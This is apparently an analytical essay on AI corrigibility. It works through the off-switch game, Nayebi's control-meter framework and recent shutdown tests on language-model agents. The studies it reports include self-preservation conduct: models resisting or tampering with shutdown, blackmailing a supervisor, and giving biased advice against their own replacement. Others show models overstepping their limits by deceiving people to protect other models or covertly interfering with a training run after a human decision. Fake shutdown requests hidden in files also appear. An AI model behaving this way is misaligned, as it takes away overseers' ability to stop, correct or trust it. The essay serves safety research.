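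This assumes that the agent's probabilities are right. If 10% of the actions are in fact bad, the agent still calculates a Δ of 0.01 and takes about 100 harmful actions in every 1,000. Because it never asks, it never hears the refusals that would have revealed its mistake. Gleave, commenting on the post, prefers an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated. An agent that skips most of its questions needs another way to check its calibration, such as observing the results of its actions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the separate problem of how to allocate scarce human attention.

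A penalty for asking questions, which makes an agent skip questions about routine actions, can also make it obey an order to stop instead of questioning it. In the hundred-night example, if the owner confuses "wait" and "off" 1% of the time, staying on to ask about B is worth 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 to the assistant. If the penalty for a question is 1, the assistant does better to shut down.

### Is an agent that skips questions corrigible?

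An agent that acts without asking is incorrigible by the test of the off-switch game. Freedman and Gleave find this unsatisfactory because their agent still values feedback and would shut down if someone explicitly told it to.

Many people accept such an arrangement with other machines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that a corrigible agent may check in more often than its users want, and cites Ben Shneiderman's example of a self-driving car. The passenger chooses the destination and can tell the car to stop at any point, but doesn't approve each turn. Programmers seem to move toward this arrangement as they gain experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code let the agent approve its own actions more often, but also interrupt it more often.

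By Carey and Everitt's definition, an agent that always stops when told is obedient, even if it acts without asking questions. It is less clear that people will be vigilant, because questions also tell the owner what the agent is about to do. A passenger can see the car heading for a wall, but the owner of a program that makes 1,000 small changes to a database may not notice the ten bad ones, and so has no reason to say "off". To keep such an agent under control, people need another way to see what it is doing.

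Freedman and Gleave propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. In their examples, agents that fail the strict test usually pause, skip a round or ask for more information, and are unlikely to take the action the human has just refused. The hotel assistant that ignores "off", for example, doesn't book chain A. Freedman and Gleave suggest that corrigibility may "fail gracefully" in such cases, and call for research on which partial forms of it would prevent catastrophes.

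This is a real difference from an agent that overrides a refusal, but it depends on idling being harmless, which the model assumes by giving a skipped round a value of 0. If the owner says "off" because the running assistant is leaking their card details, every extra round does damage, even if the assistant makes no bookings. An agent that can't represent this reason for the order will interpret it as information about the hotels.

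The commenter who objected to small actions accepted that corrigibility comes in degrees but doubted that agents of this type belong near the corrigible end. Such an agent lets people correct its beliefs about what they want, but the commenter wanted people to be able to correct how it forms those beliefs too, and so on at every higher level. An author replied that the claim was only about some of the behaviour in the examples, and that it was not yet clear whether such behaviour forms a coherent class.

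Some researchers already measure related properties by degree. Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gives language models a "corrigibility score" based on how they rate futures in which their own preferences have reversed. The score reflects how much worse a model rates a reversal when the preference is stronger, and larger models in the study were less corrigible by this measure. However, the score concerns changes of values, and a model might rate those poorly and still shut down when told.

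A single rate of obedience can also mislead. Suppose one agent ignores a random 5% of its orders to stop, and another ignores only the 1% that arrive when it has the most left to do. The second agent scores better. But in the hundred-night example, the value of ignoring "off" falls from 49.5 on the first night to 0.5 on the ninety-ninth, so a test near the end of a task could find near-perfect obedience in an agent that would have refused to stop at the beginning.

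## How control can erode through small steps

An agent can obey every order to stop and still become harder to stop over time, because its ordinary actions can leave people less able to give the order or enforce it. Each action may be too minor for the agent to ask about.

Suppose the hotel assistant's owner can stop an unwanted booking by pressing a button in the app, blocking the card, or phoning the hotel. Each method works 90% of the time, independently of the others, so all three fail for only one in 1,000 unwanted bookings. Over a few months the assistant makes three changes, each for an ordinary reason. It replaces the app with a cheaper one that has no button, moves payments to a prepaid account the owner can't block, and starts using an agency whose hotels don't take calls from guests.

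| Changes so far | Owner's chance of stopping a bad booking |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| Any one | 99% |
| Any two | 90% |
| All three | 0% |

An inspector who tests each of the three changes separately against the original arrangement finds a loss of 0.9 percentage points each time, or 2.7 points in total, but the true loss is 99.9 points. It works better to test each change against the arrangement just before it, which gives losses of 0.9, 9 and 90 points. A rule that flagged any loss above 10 points would then catch the last change, but by that stage the owner already depends on a single method that fails one time in ten.

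Smaller changes that each remove 1% of the owner's remaining control would all be too small for that rule to flag. After 100 of them, the owner would have about 37% of the original control.

The agent's own reasoning about when to ask has the same gap. Suppose full control is worth 10 to the owner and each question lowers the total value by 0.2. A change that removes 1% of the owner's remaining control loses at most 0.1, so an agent that considers each change alone never asks. After 100 such changes, the owner has lost about 6.3. Asking once about the whole series would have lowered the value by only 0.2.

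### The control meter

Nayebi extends the off-switch game to many rounds and adds a way to represent this kind of loss. A *control meter*, L, runs from 0, when people have full control, to 1, when they have none. After each action it moves to

L_{t+1} = min{1, L_t + η(a_t) + ξ_t}

Here η(a_t) is the *drift*, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose to reflect how risky the action is, and ξ_t is random noise that averages zero. Sending an email might have a drift of 0 and changing a password a drift of 0.05, so twenty password changes would fill the meter. Actions the human has approved also add drift.

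Nayebi calls an agent corrigible over many rounds if it meets four conditions in every round before shutdown:

1. *Shutdown on request.* If either player chooses "off", the agent shuts down permanently.
2. *No interference.* The agent never disables, hides or presses the switch, and never makes a move that raises the expected reading of the meter above what it would be if the agent did nothing.
3. *Corrigible subagents.* Every agent it creates meets the same conditions.
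4. *The task.* Within these limits, it does its job as well as it can.

The ban on interference keeps the expected loss of control from building up over many steps by forbidding any step that increases it. A rule that allowed a 1% increase per step would fail after enough steps.

This makes the condition very strict. Drift is never negative, so until the meter is nearly full, the agent may only take actions whose drift is exactly 0. It may not take an action with a drift of 0.001, even if the owner would approve it. Designers would therefore have to assign 0 to every action the agent needs for its job, and the condition protects people only if those assignments are correct.

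The meter also can't represent the hotel example properly, because it gives an action the same drift whatever came before it. If designers set the drift of each change to 0.009, its effect on the original arrangement, the meter reads 0.027 when the owner has no control left. They could make drift depend on the situation too, but then somebody would have to track which ways of stopping the assistant still worked.

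### The five ranked rewards

The four conditions describe how an agent should behave. To produce that behaviour, Nayebi gives the agent five rewards in each round, in order of priority:

1. *Deference.* The agent gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. *Keeping the switch working.* It loses reward in proportion to any change it causes in the probability that an order to shut down would work.
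3. *Truthfulness.* It gets +1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact.* It loses reward for changing a list of other measures, such as whether its own values are still the ones its designers gave it. The penalty is the average change across the list.
5. *The task.* It gets the value of the outcome to the human, which must lie between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ that decrease down the list and give the task very little influence. For example, if B is 10 and the weights are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.01, replacing the worst booking with the best adds 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 to the assistant's score. A lie lowers the score by 4, and acting without approval lowers it by 8.

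In a single round, such an assistant always asks and always tells the truth, no matter how confident it is about the hotel or how often its owner makes mistakes. This improves on the original game, where a confident agent with an error-prone owner stops asking. *The Oversight Game* presents the framework as an alternative that doesn't need the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences.

Small impacts are harder to rule out because the low-impact penalty is an average, so a change to one measure in a list of 20 counts for a twentieth of its size. If the assistant makes it 10 percentage points harder for the owner to get a refund, the penalty is 0.005. With the weights above, a hotel that is better by 1 adds 0.01 to the score, which outweighs the penalty. To prevent this, the low-impact weight would have to be more than 4,000 times the task weight, not 100 times.

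The penalty for affecting the switch and the penalty for impact both compare the agent's move with doing nothing in the same round. That comparison already includes whatever the agent did in earlier rounds, so each penalty measures only the current step.

The newest version of the paper suggests two ways of handling very small penalties. One rounds every penalty up to the next multiple of a fixed unit, which helps against erosion because a hundred tiny steps then add up to a penalty of at least a hundred units. The other ignores penalties below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent could take a hundred steps with an impact of 0.009 each and receive no penalty.

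Both penalties also apply to changes in either direction, so an agent that repaired its own broken switch would lose reward even if it had permission. Nayebi, who wants to discourage agents from accumulating options, counts this as an advantage. But Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and the list of criteria that Nayebi's design is meant to satisfy omits this one.

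### How far ahead the agent can look

For an agent whose rewards and planning may be slightly wrong, Nayebi's multi-round theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has an impact that the fourth reward penalises. For an agent that does none of these things, it gives an upper limit on the probability that the control meter passes a given level. It also gives a condition under which people do at least as well with the agent as they would by shutting it down at the start.

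Weights that work in one round can fail over many, because small gains on the task add up, as do small losses of control. Suppose the assistant could improve every later booking from the worst to the best by acting once without approval. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the later rounds together count 99 times as much as the present one, so the assistant gains 0.2 × 99 = 19.8 and loses only 8 by not asking.

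To exclude such cases, the theorem requires a large *margin* for each type of violation. The margin is the least that the agent loses in the current round by committing the violation, after allowing for everything it might gain on lower-ranked rewards. Each margin must exceed

2 · B_max · γ / (1 − γ)

where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is an upper limit on the size of one round's total reward. In the example, B_max is 10.1. The margins are 2.8 for deference, 2.8 for truthfulness and, if every impact penalty is either 0 or 1, 0.8 for low impact.

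| Discount factor | Every margin must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 181.8 |
| 0.5 | 20.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.24 |
| 0.03 | 0.62 |

Only the last row works for this assistant, and better weights don't help much. The low-impact margin can't be more than α₄. The three weights above α₄ are all larger than it, so B_max is more than 4α₄. The condition therefore implies

α₄ > 8α₄ · γ / (1 − γ)

which holds only if γ is below 1/9. Meeting the condition for deference as well brings the limit down to 1/11.

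An agent with a discount factor of 1/11 gives a reward two rounds away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. By comparison, the agent in Holtman's car factory had a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent can have impacts so small that the smallest possible penalty is 0.01, the limit on the discount factor drops to about 1/800. The theorem is therefore most restrictive for the small steps that erode control gradually.

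The proof in Nayebi's appendix gives looser limits: 1/2 for deference and truthfulness, and 1/3 for low impact when every impact penalty is 0 or 1. It reaches 1/3 by raising α₄ alone while keeping it below the other three weights. But α₄ soon reaches the next weight up, and after that all four have to rise together, which also raises B_max.

For a more patient agent, the appendix recommends clipping the rewards, or capping their size. But clipping the total reward also shrinks the margins. If each round's reward lies between −K and K, no margin can exceed 2K. The condition requires margins greater than 2K · γ/(1 − γ), so it can't hold once γ reaches 1/2.

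Errors are a further difficulty. The limit on the probability of a violation is proportional to the size of the agent's errors, and *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* (2025), Nayebi's summary of the work, emphasises that it grows linearly rather than exponentially. That is true of the size of the errors, but the limit also contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

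where T is the number of rounds. This grows exponentially with T. At a discount factor of 1/11 it is about 2.6 billion for ten rounds, and smaller discount factors make it larger. An agent that gives round ten almost no weight loses almost nothing, as measured from the start, by misbehaving in that round. Its plan can therefore be very close to optimal overall and still contain a violation late on. If the agent makes no errors at all, the probability of a violation is 0 for any number of rounds.

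### The exchange about short-sightedness

A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* doubted that ranked goals would work for an agent that maximises expected value. Unless such an agent is certain how its options affect the top goal, it will keep finding tiny differences between them on that goal and never consider the lower-ranked goals. The commenter thought that avoiding this would require a short-sighted agent that could predict the relevant part of its future with certainty.

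Nayebi replied that the four safety rewards are already short-sighted. Each tests a single round, and the best move on that test doesn't depend on predictions about later rounds. Only the task reward depends on later rounds, and it ranks below the others. The commenter accepted that the formalism does what they wanted, but thought it would be hard to build an actual AI that was "appropriately myopic" about the safety rewards.

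The reply is right about how the rewards are calculated. But the agent in the theorem maximises the discounted sum of all five rewards, so it also has a reason to collect future safety rewards, and this can undermine deference. In the multi-round game, as in the original, the owner can refuse a booking only by ordering a shutdown. Suppose the owner would refuse tonight's hotel but approve all the later ones. The deference reward is 0 when the agent makes no move, so on a natural reading a stopped agent earns no more of it.

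With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting tonight then earns the assistant 1 in deference rewards and nothing afterwards. Booking without approval loses 1 tonight but lets the assistant ask every night from then on, which is worth 9 in the long run. The assistant therefore gets more reward by skipping tonight's question so that it can ask later ones. Counting only deference rewards, this happens whenever the discount factor is above 2/3.

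Designers could avoid this by continuing to credit the safety rewards in full after a shutdown. Waiting tonight would then be worth 10 and booking without approval 8. A violation could gain the agent only a better result on the task, and designers can make the task weight as small as necessary. With a discount factor of 0.99 and impact penalties of 0 or 1, lowering α₅ in the example from 0.01 to just under 0.0005 would be enough if the agent always has a truthful option with no impact. Alternatively, the agent could apply the safety rewards only to the current round and plan ahead only for the task, which is closer to what Nayebi's reply describes. Either change would give a more useful theorem than the published one because it could cover patient agents.

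A short-sighted agent could still be useful if someone else looked ahead for it. Hudson mentions a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-Myopic Approval, in which an AI optimises a human's prediction of value, but only over the short term. The human would then have to foresee any gradual loss of control and account for it in those predictions.

### The limit on losing control

For an agent that commits no violations, the theorem states that the probability of the control meter rising above a level λ within T rounds is at most

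exp(−λ² / 2T)

The meter stops at 1, so λ is at most 1. The lowest value the formula can give is therefore exp(−1/2), or about 0.61, for one round, 0.95 for ten rounds and 0.995 for 100 rounds. Nayebi correctly describes the probability of losing control as "strictly bounded away from 1", but the theorem would still allow a 99% chance of losing nearly all control within 100 rounds.

The formula is weak because the proof allows the meter to move its full length in one round. If the meter could move by at most 0.01 per round, the same method would show that the chance of passing 0.5 within 100 rounds is below 4 in a million. Over 10,000 rounds, the upper limit on that chance would rise to 88%.

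A more basic problem is that the proof assumes there is no erosion to begin with. Nayebi takes it as given that the agent meets the ban on interference, so the drift has already gone and only the noise can move the meter. The proof also starts the meter at 0. A quantity that starts at 0, can't fall below 0 and never rises on average has to stay at 0, so there would be nothing left to limit. (The formula for the meter avoids this only because it lets the noise push the reading below 0, outside its stated range.)

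The five rewards don't guarantee that the agent obeys the ban. None of them depends on the meter, which the newest version describes as a mathematical device that the agent is neither rewarded for nor able to game. The assistant could ask permission for twenty password changes, describe each one truthfully, and fill the meter by making them all. Under the theorem, this would be a violation only if the changes affected something on the low-impact list, so protection against erosion depends on whether the designers thought of the right measures.

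Nayebi considers an agent that tries to interfere with those measures, for instance by proposing a faulty sensor. The low-impact penalty should discourage such interference, because the comparison with doing nothing depends on the environment and not on the agent's plans. In practice, separate monitors that the agent can't influence might estimate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

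### Whether people are better off

The theorem's last part compares the agent with an immediate shutdown. Let *g* be the lowest expected task value in any round without a violation. For an agent that makes no errors, the theorem guarantees that people gain at least

(g − B) · (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

compared with shutting the agent down at the start. Since B is the most that any round can be worth, *g* can't exceed B, and the guaranteed gain is negative unless every round is worth the maximum. If every booking is worth 6, B is 10 and the discount factor is 1/11, the theorem guarantees only that the owner loses no more than 4.4 over a long run. Nayebi notes that the condition is meaningful only when *g* is at least B. But even when the two are equal, the formula for how much error the agent may make comes to exactly 0.

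This flaw looks easy to fix. The proof allows for an immediate shutdown being worth as much as B in every round. If shutdown is worth 0, as in the original game, the same reasoning guarantees a gain of 6.6 in this example.

The theorem also counts acting without approval as a violation in every round, however trivial the action, so it describes an agent that interrupts the owner to ask about every step. Control can still erode through actions that the owner approves, though not through actions that the owner never hears of. An owner who answers questions about the app, the prepaid account and the agency a month apart is in the same position as the inspector who tests each change separately.

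### Separating safety from the task

Nayebi's four conditions are less restrictive than the theorem, because they allow an agent to act without approval as long as the action doesn't change the measure of control. They also give people a way to specify gradual loss of control and argue about it. Two engineers who disagree about whether an agent is eroding control can ask which actions have a drift above 0, and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

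The argument for keeping safety separate from the task doesn't depend on the multi-round theorem either. In slides for a January 2026 talk, Nayebi points out that an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. In the example, a booking worth 1,000 would add 10 to the assistant's score, more than the 8 it loses by acting without approval. Capping the task reward at 10 before it is weighted prevents this. The five rewards still add up to a single number, so the protection comes from the cap and the weights.

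Developers commonly train language models on a single learned score that combines helpfulness with safety, so a gain in one can offset a lapse in the other. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* suggests using that score only as the task reward, ranked below the four safety rewards.

Nayebi has become more cautious about how soon developers could use the design. The July 2025 version called it the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility and proposed ways to measure each reward in current language models, such as measuring deference by the probability that a model produces a stop token. The version published in February 2026 leaves these out. It describes the results as a formal solution but not a "turn-key solution" for current models, and recommends the framework as a guide to what developers should learn to measure. In the talk, Nayebi said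 that what probability of failure is acceptable depends on where people deploy the agent. For runs of more than a few rounds, the published formulas are too loose for developers to determine the probability of failure.

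## What shutdown tests on language-model agents show

Developers can also test an agent and count how often it fails. Most recent tests use *language-model agents*, which are language models connected to tools such as a command line. The agent in the off-switch game picks the action its formula ranks highest. Nobody has such a formula for a language model, so researchers can record what the model does but can't be sure why. They look mainly for *shutdown resistance*, in which a model keeps working after learning that someone is about to stop it or wants it to stop.

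### The maths test

The best-known experiment, which tested for tampering, comes from Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. They had thirteen models solve a series of maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, each model saw a notice that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. Thorstad reports that the researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

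Telling the models to comply with a shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that Grok 4 should comply even if its task was unfinished, it still resisted in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

The notice in the maths test gave the models no evidence that their plan was bad, so they lacked the off-switch agent's reason to accept shutdown. Thorstad finds the basic result unsurprising because the models had a task to complete and nothing suggested that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Thornley's theorem would also lead us to expect resistance from an agent that prefers carrying on.

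### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a simpler explanation, that the models couldn't tell which of two conflicting instructions took priority. In their version of the test, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown partway through would make it fail. To check their explanation, they changed the instructions and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

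| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Statement that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

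The strict definition counts trying to submit answers early or save work as a failure. Gemini often did these things, so the 7% in the top row doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. The 100% result doesn't rule out rare failures, because a model that fails in none of 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the resistance might return with more runs or a modified test.

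Rajamanoharan and Nanda also read Gemini's written reasoning. Every time it failed to comply despite the advance warning, its stated reason was the need to finish its task or keep its progress. In 89% of those failures, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. They conclude that the experiment is evidence of a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and only weak evidence of a drive to survive, though they don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

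According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade replied that clearer instructions reduce resistance but often don't eliminate it, and that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own set-up and found it less effective than the DeepMind wording. One difference may be that the DeepMind wording explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes stopped using its tools, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown.

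The two groups disagree less about motives than the dispute suggests. Palisade called its paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, so it too attributes the behaviour to unfinished work. Russell's coffee-fetching machine would also resist shutdown in order to finish its task, without needing a wish to live.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected to calling this ambiguity, arguing that the models had noticed that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but gave explicit instructions more weight when they received them. One of the post's authors replied that a model might avoid shutdown to finish its current task, or because training had taught it to preserve itself in general, and that the experiment gave no reason to believe the latter. The commenter answered that avoiding shutdown to finish a task was already the problem, because more capable models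 will find more unwanted actions that help with more tasks, and nobody can forbid all of them in a prompt.

For someone who wants a working off switch, the commenter's point matters more than the motive, because the switch fails either way. But the DeepMind result does show that a simple remedy worked for these models when the developer foresaw the conflict. The result is less useful for cases where nobody thought to say which instruction took priority.

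Palisade's researchers have suggested that models resist shutdown partly because they are trained on maths and coding tasks, which mainly reward a correct final answer. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that, if so, resistance is a side effect of the training that makes models good at finishing tasks, and that telling a model afterwards not to resist can't be a complete solution.

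### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad does not expect sceptics to deny that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones probably will. The dispute is over whether this shows that models will resist shutdown when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. Thorstad gives four reasons why the Palisade experiment provides little support for that inference.

One objection to these results is that nothing terrible happens in the experiment if a model keeps going. The off-switch game gives this objection some support, because an unsure agent has more reason to accept a shutdown order when a mistake would be worse. But the agent has to realise that a catastrophe is possible. An agent about to cause one by accident might see nothing wrong with its task, just as the models saw nothing wrong with their maths problems.

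Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task, and notes that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a poor reputation for safety. But Grok 4 stood out only in the runs where the researchers had told the models to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models each resisted about nine times out of ten, and a user who gives a model some maths problems is unlikely to think of including the instruction.

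The remaining reason is the DeepMind result. It is good evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't test Grok 4, the model that had resisted shutdown the most. Thorstad concludes from their work that people should give clear shutdown orders and explain the reasons for them.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of its work

More recent work partly addresses the complaint about a single task. The ShutdownMod tests by Biyani and colleagues interrupt recorded work on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (bugs to fix in existing software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (developers' real conversations with coding agents). Seven models each received six differently worded requests at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

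The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The researchers also ran a smaller test on the two benchmarks without the signature check, so the request was only text. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the model didn't stop.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check |
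|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0 | 23.0 | 0 |

These rates are far below Palisade's 88% to 95%, but the experiments measure different things because ShutdownMod gives a model no mechanism to tamper with.

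A model may have good reason to ignore an unsigned shutdown request, because otherwise anyone who can put text in front of it could stop it. Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake shutdown requests in files and query results that each model read during its work. Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them and Grok 4.6 for 15, whereas Claude Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. Some of the high figures in the columns without a check therefore reflect suspicion that would protect an agent from forgers. Holtman preferred an agent that stops for any press of the off switch, even one from a falling rock, but that choice is harder to defend when the press may come from an attacker.

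In the SWE-chat tests, 61% of the responses that didn't comply came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task took priority or was nearly finished. Kimi treated a token-budget warning that ended with an order to stop as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

Some failures are less serious than the label suggests. In about 18% of the SWE-chat cases with a stated reason, the model agreed to stop without asking for more time, but chose the "postpone" action. But in most failures on the two benchmarks, the model silently issued its next command, so an overseer who looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

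Testing at many points in a task reveals differences that a single test would miss. On SWE-bench, the share of responses that didn't comply rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, and DeepSeek's rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. In the hundred-night hotel example, by contrast, the value of ignoring an order shrinks as the trip goes on. But a bug fix may be worth nothing until the agent submits it. If a fix is worth 10 and takes nine hours of work, each of which subtracts 1, carrying on is worth 1 at the start and 9 after eight hours. An agent that reasoned this way would lose the most from a shutdown just before it finished.

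The other two sources don't follow this pattern. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% near the start to 2.9% near the end, largely because it flagged fewer of the later requests as suspicious. The overall rate on SWE-chat barely changed. A developer therefore can't assume that results from one point in a task, or from one kind of task, apply to the rest.

The recordings of real developers also make the tests harder to recognise as tests. Two other language models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. They gave the SWE-chat tests an average of 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of genuine use. The two benchmarks averaged 0.95 and 0.98. These scores don't show whether the tested models noticed the difference, but a model that behaves well only when observed would have fewer clues that it was being tested.

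ShutdownMod bears more directly on continued running than the maths test does, but each test blocks further work on the task. A reply of "stop" doesn't show that the process stays stopped, and the test can't show whether a model would obey ten orders in a row during the same job.

### Influencing the decision to shut down

An agent can also try to prevent a shutdown by pressuring the people who decide on it. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a Claude 4 model read fictional company emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios and found that models from each of the main companies sometimes behaved harmfully.

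The model in the blackmail case didn't tamper with the switch or disobey anyone. In Carey and Everitt's terms, its threat is part of the agent's first decision. If the frightened supervisor then told the model to carry on, the model would count as corrigible in the three-move game.

Anthropic has since greatly reduced this behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such dilemmas, including the blackmail case. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the model also explained its values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples lowered the rate about as much, even though in these the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

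They warn that training on situations like those in a test can lower the score without making the model safer elsewhere. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations very different from those it was trained on. A low score on a well-known shutdown test could therefore mean that the developer trained the model on situations very similar to the test.

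Asking a model how it feels about being replaced has a similar weakness. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that newer models express less aversion to retirement than older ones, but suspects that they have adapted to a bad relationship with their developers. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, compare a model's decisions instead. Each of 23 models decided twice whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average, once in the role of the existing system and once in the role of the replacement.

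The *self-preservation rate* is the share of cases in which a model keeps the existing system when playing that system but recommends the replacement when playing the replacement. Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%, including GPT-5.2 at 61%. Models often brought up the risks and costs of switching when they played the existing system, but they dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement. The inconsistency was greatest when the two systems were almost equally good, which is also when a human would find it hardest to spot a biased recommendation.

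A human who relies on such advice may never give a shutdown order. However, the models were playing assigned roles, and a model told that it is the candidate system may argue for the candidate as a lawyer would for a client. Instructions also made a large difference. Telling a non-reasoning version of Qwen to accept replacement lowered its rate from 77% to 32%, and the rate for a reasoning version fell from 33% to 3%.

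Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the next lowest, 14%. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic trained only these two of its released Claude models on dilemmas resembling its blackmail test, and some of those dilemmas offered the model a chance to avoid shutdown. That training may partly explain their low rates. Migliarini and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4.5 agreed to give way to nearly any rival, even some with lower benchmark scores. Its low rate may therefore reflect a habit of deferring without weighing the evidence much.

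### Protecting other models and shaping successors

People increasingly use one agent to supervise others, so an order to stop a subagent may have to pass through another agent. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, describes an experiment in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven at least sometimes acted to protect the other model, and their actions included deceiving people and disabling the shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) warns businesses that a supervising agent might inflate its review of another agent if a poor review could get that agent shut down. Nayebi's assumption that an order reaches every subagent would fail if the agent in between chose not to pass it on.

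*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a related case with newer models. An agent on a fictional AI research project had objected to a training run that it believed would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader had heard the objection and decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run in 19 of 20 trials and hid its interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference in a combined 200 trials, but they often blocked or changed the run openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 trials, the highest count among them.

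All of these agents acted against a human decision, but only the hidden interference took away the leader's chance to reverse the agent's action. The difference is like the one between booking a hotel without asking and disabling the off switch. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures and developed this one partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their figures show that the behaviour recurs but not which model is safest. In 12 of its 20 trials, Gemini's output also mentioned that it might be in a test.

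Models may accept replacement by their own successors more readily than by unrelated models. Migliarini and colleagues found that describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the existing system lowered the self-preservation rate, while describing it as a competitor raised it. In trials that used real benchmark results, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger results.

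In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) explored what happens when a model has a definite idea of what "I" refers to. They trained versions of five openly available models on short dialogues that identified the model with its weights, its running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values. Each version became more likely to reject a proposal that would end the thing it identified with. For instance, versions that identified with their running process rejected a plan to terminate it 52 percentage points more often than the original models.

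The other four kinds of version agreed to shutdown in 74% to 95% of responses if an identical copy would take over, compared with 47% for the originals. A test that offered only this choice would make them look more corrigible than the originals. But when the replacement was an unrelated system, they agreed in only 13% to 52% of responses, compared with 58% for the originals. They accepted shutdown more readily when what they identified with would continue elsewhere. If an agent had made an identical copy itself, the copy would be a subagent, and stopping the original would not bring about the shutdown event.

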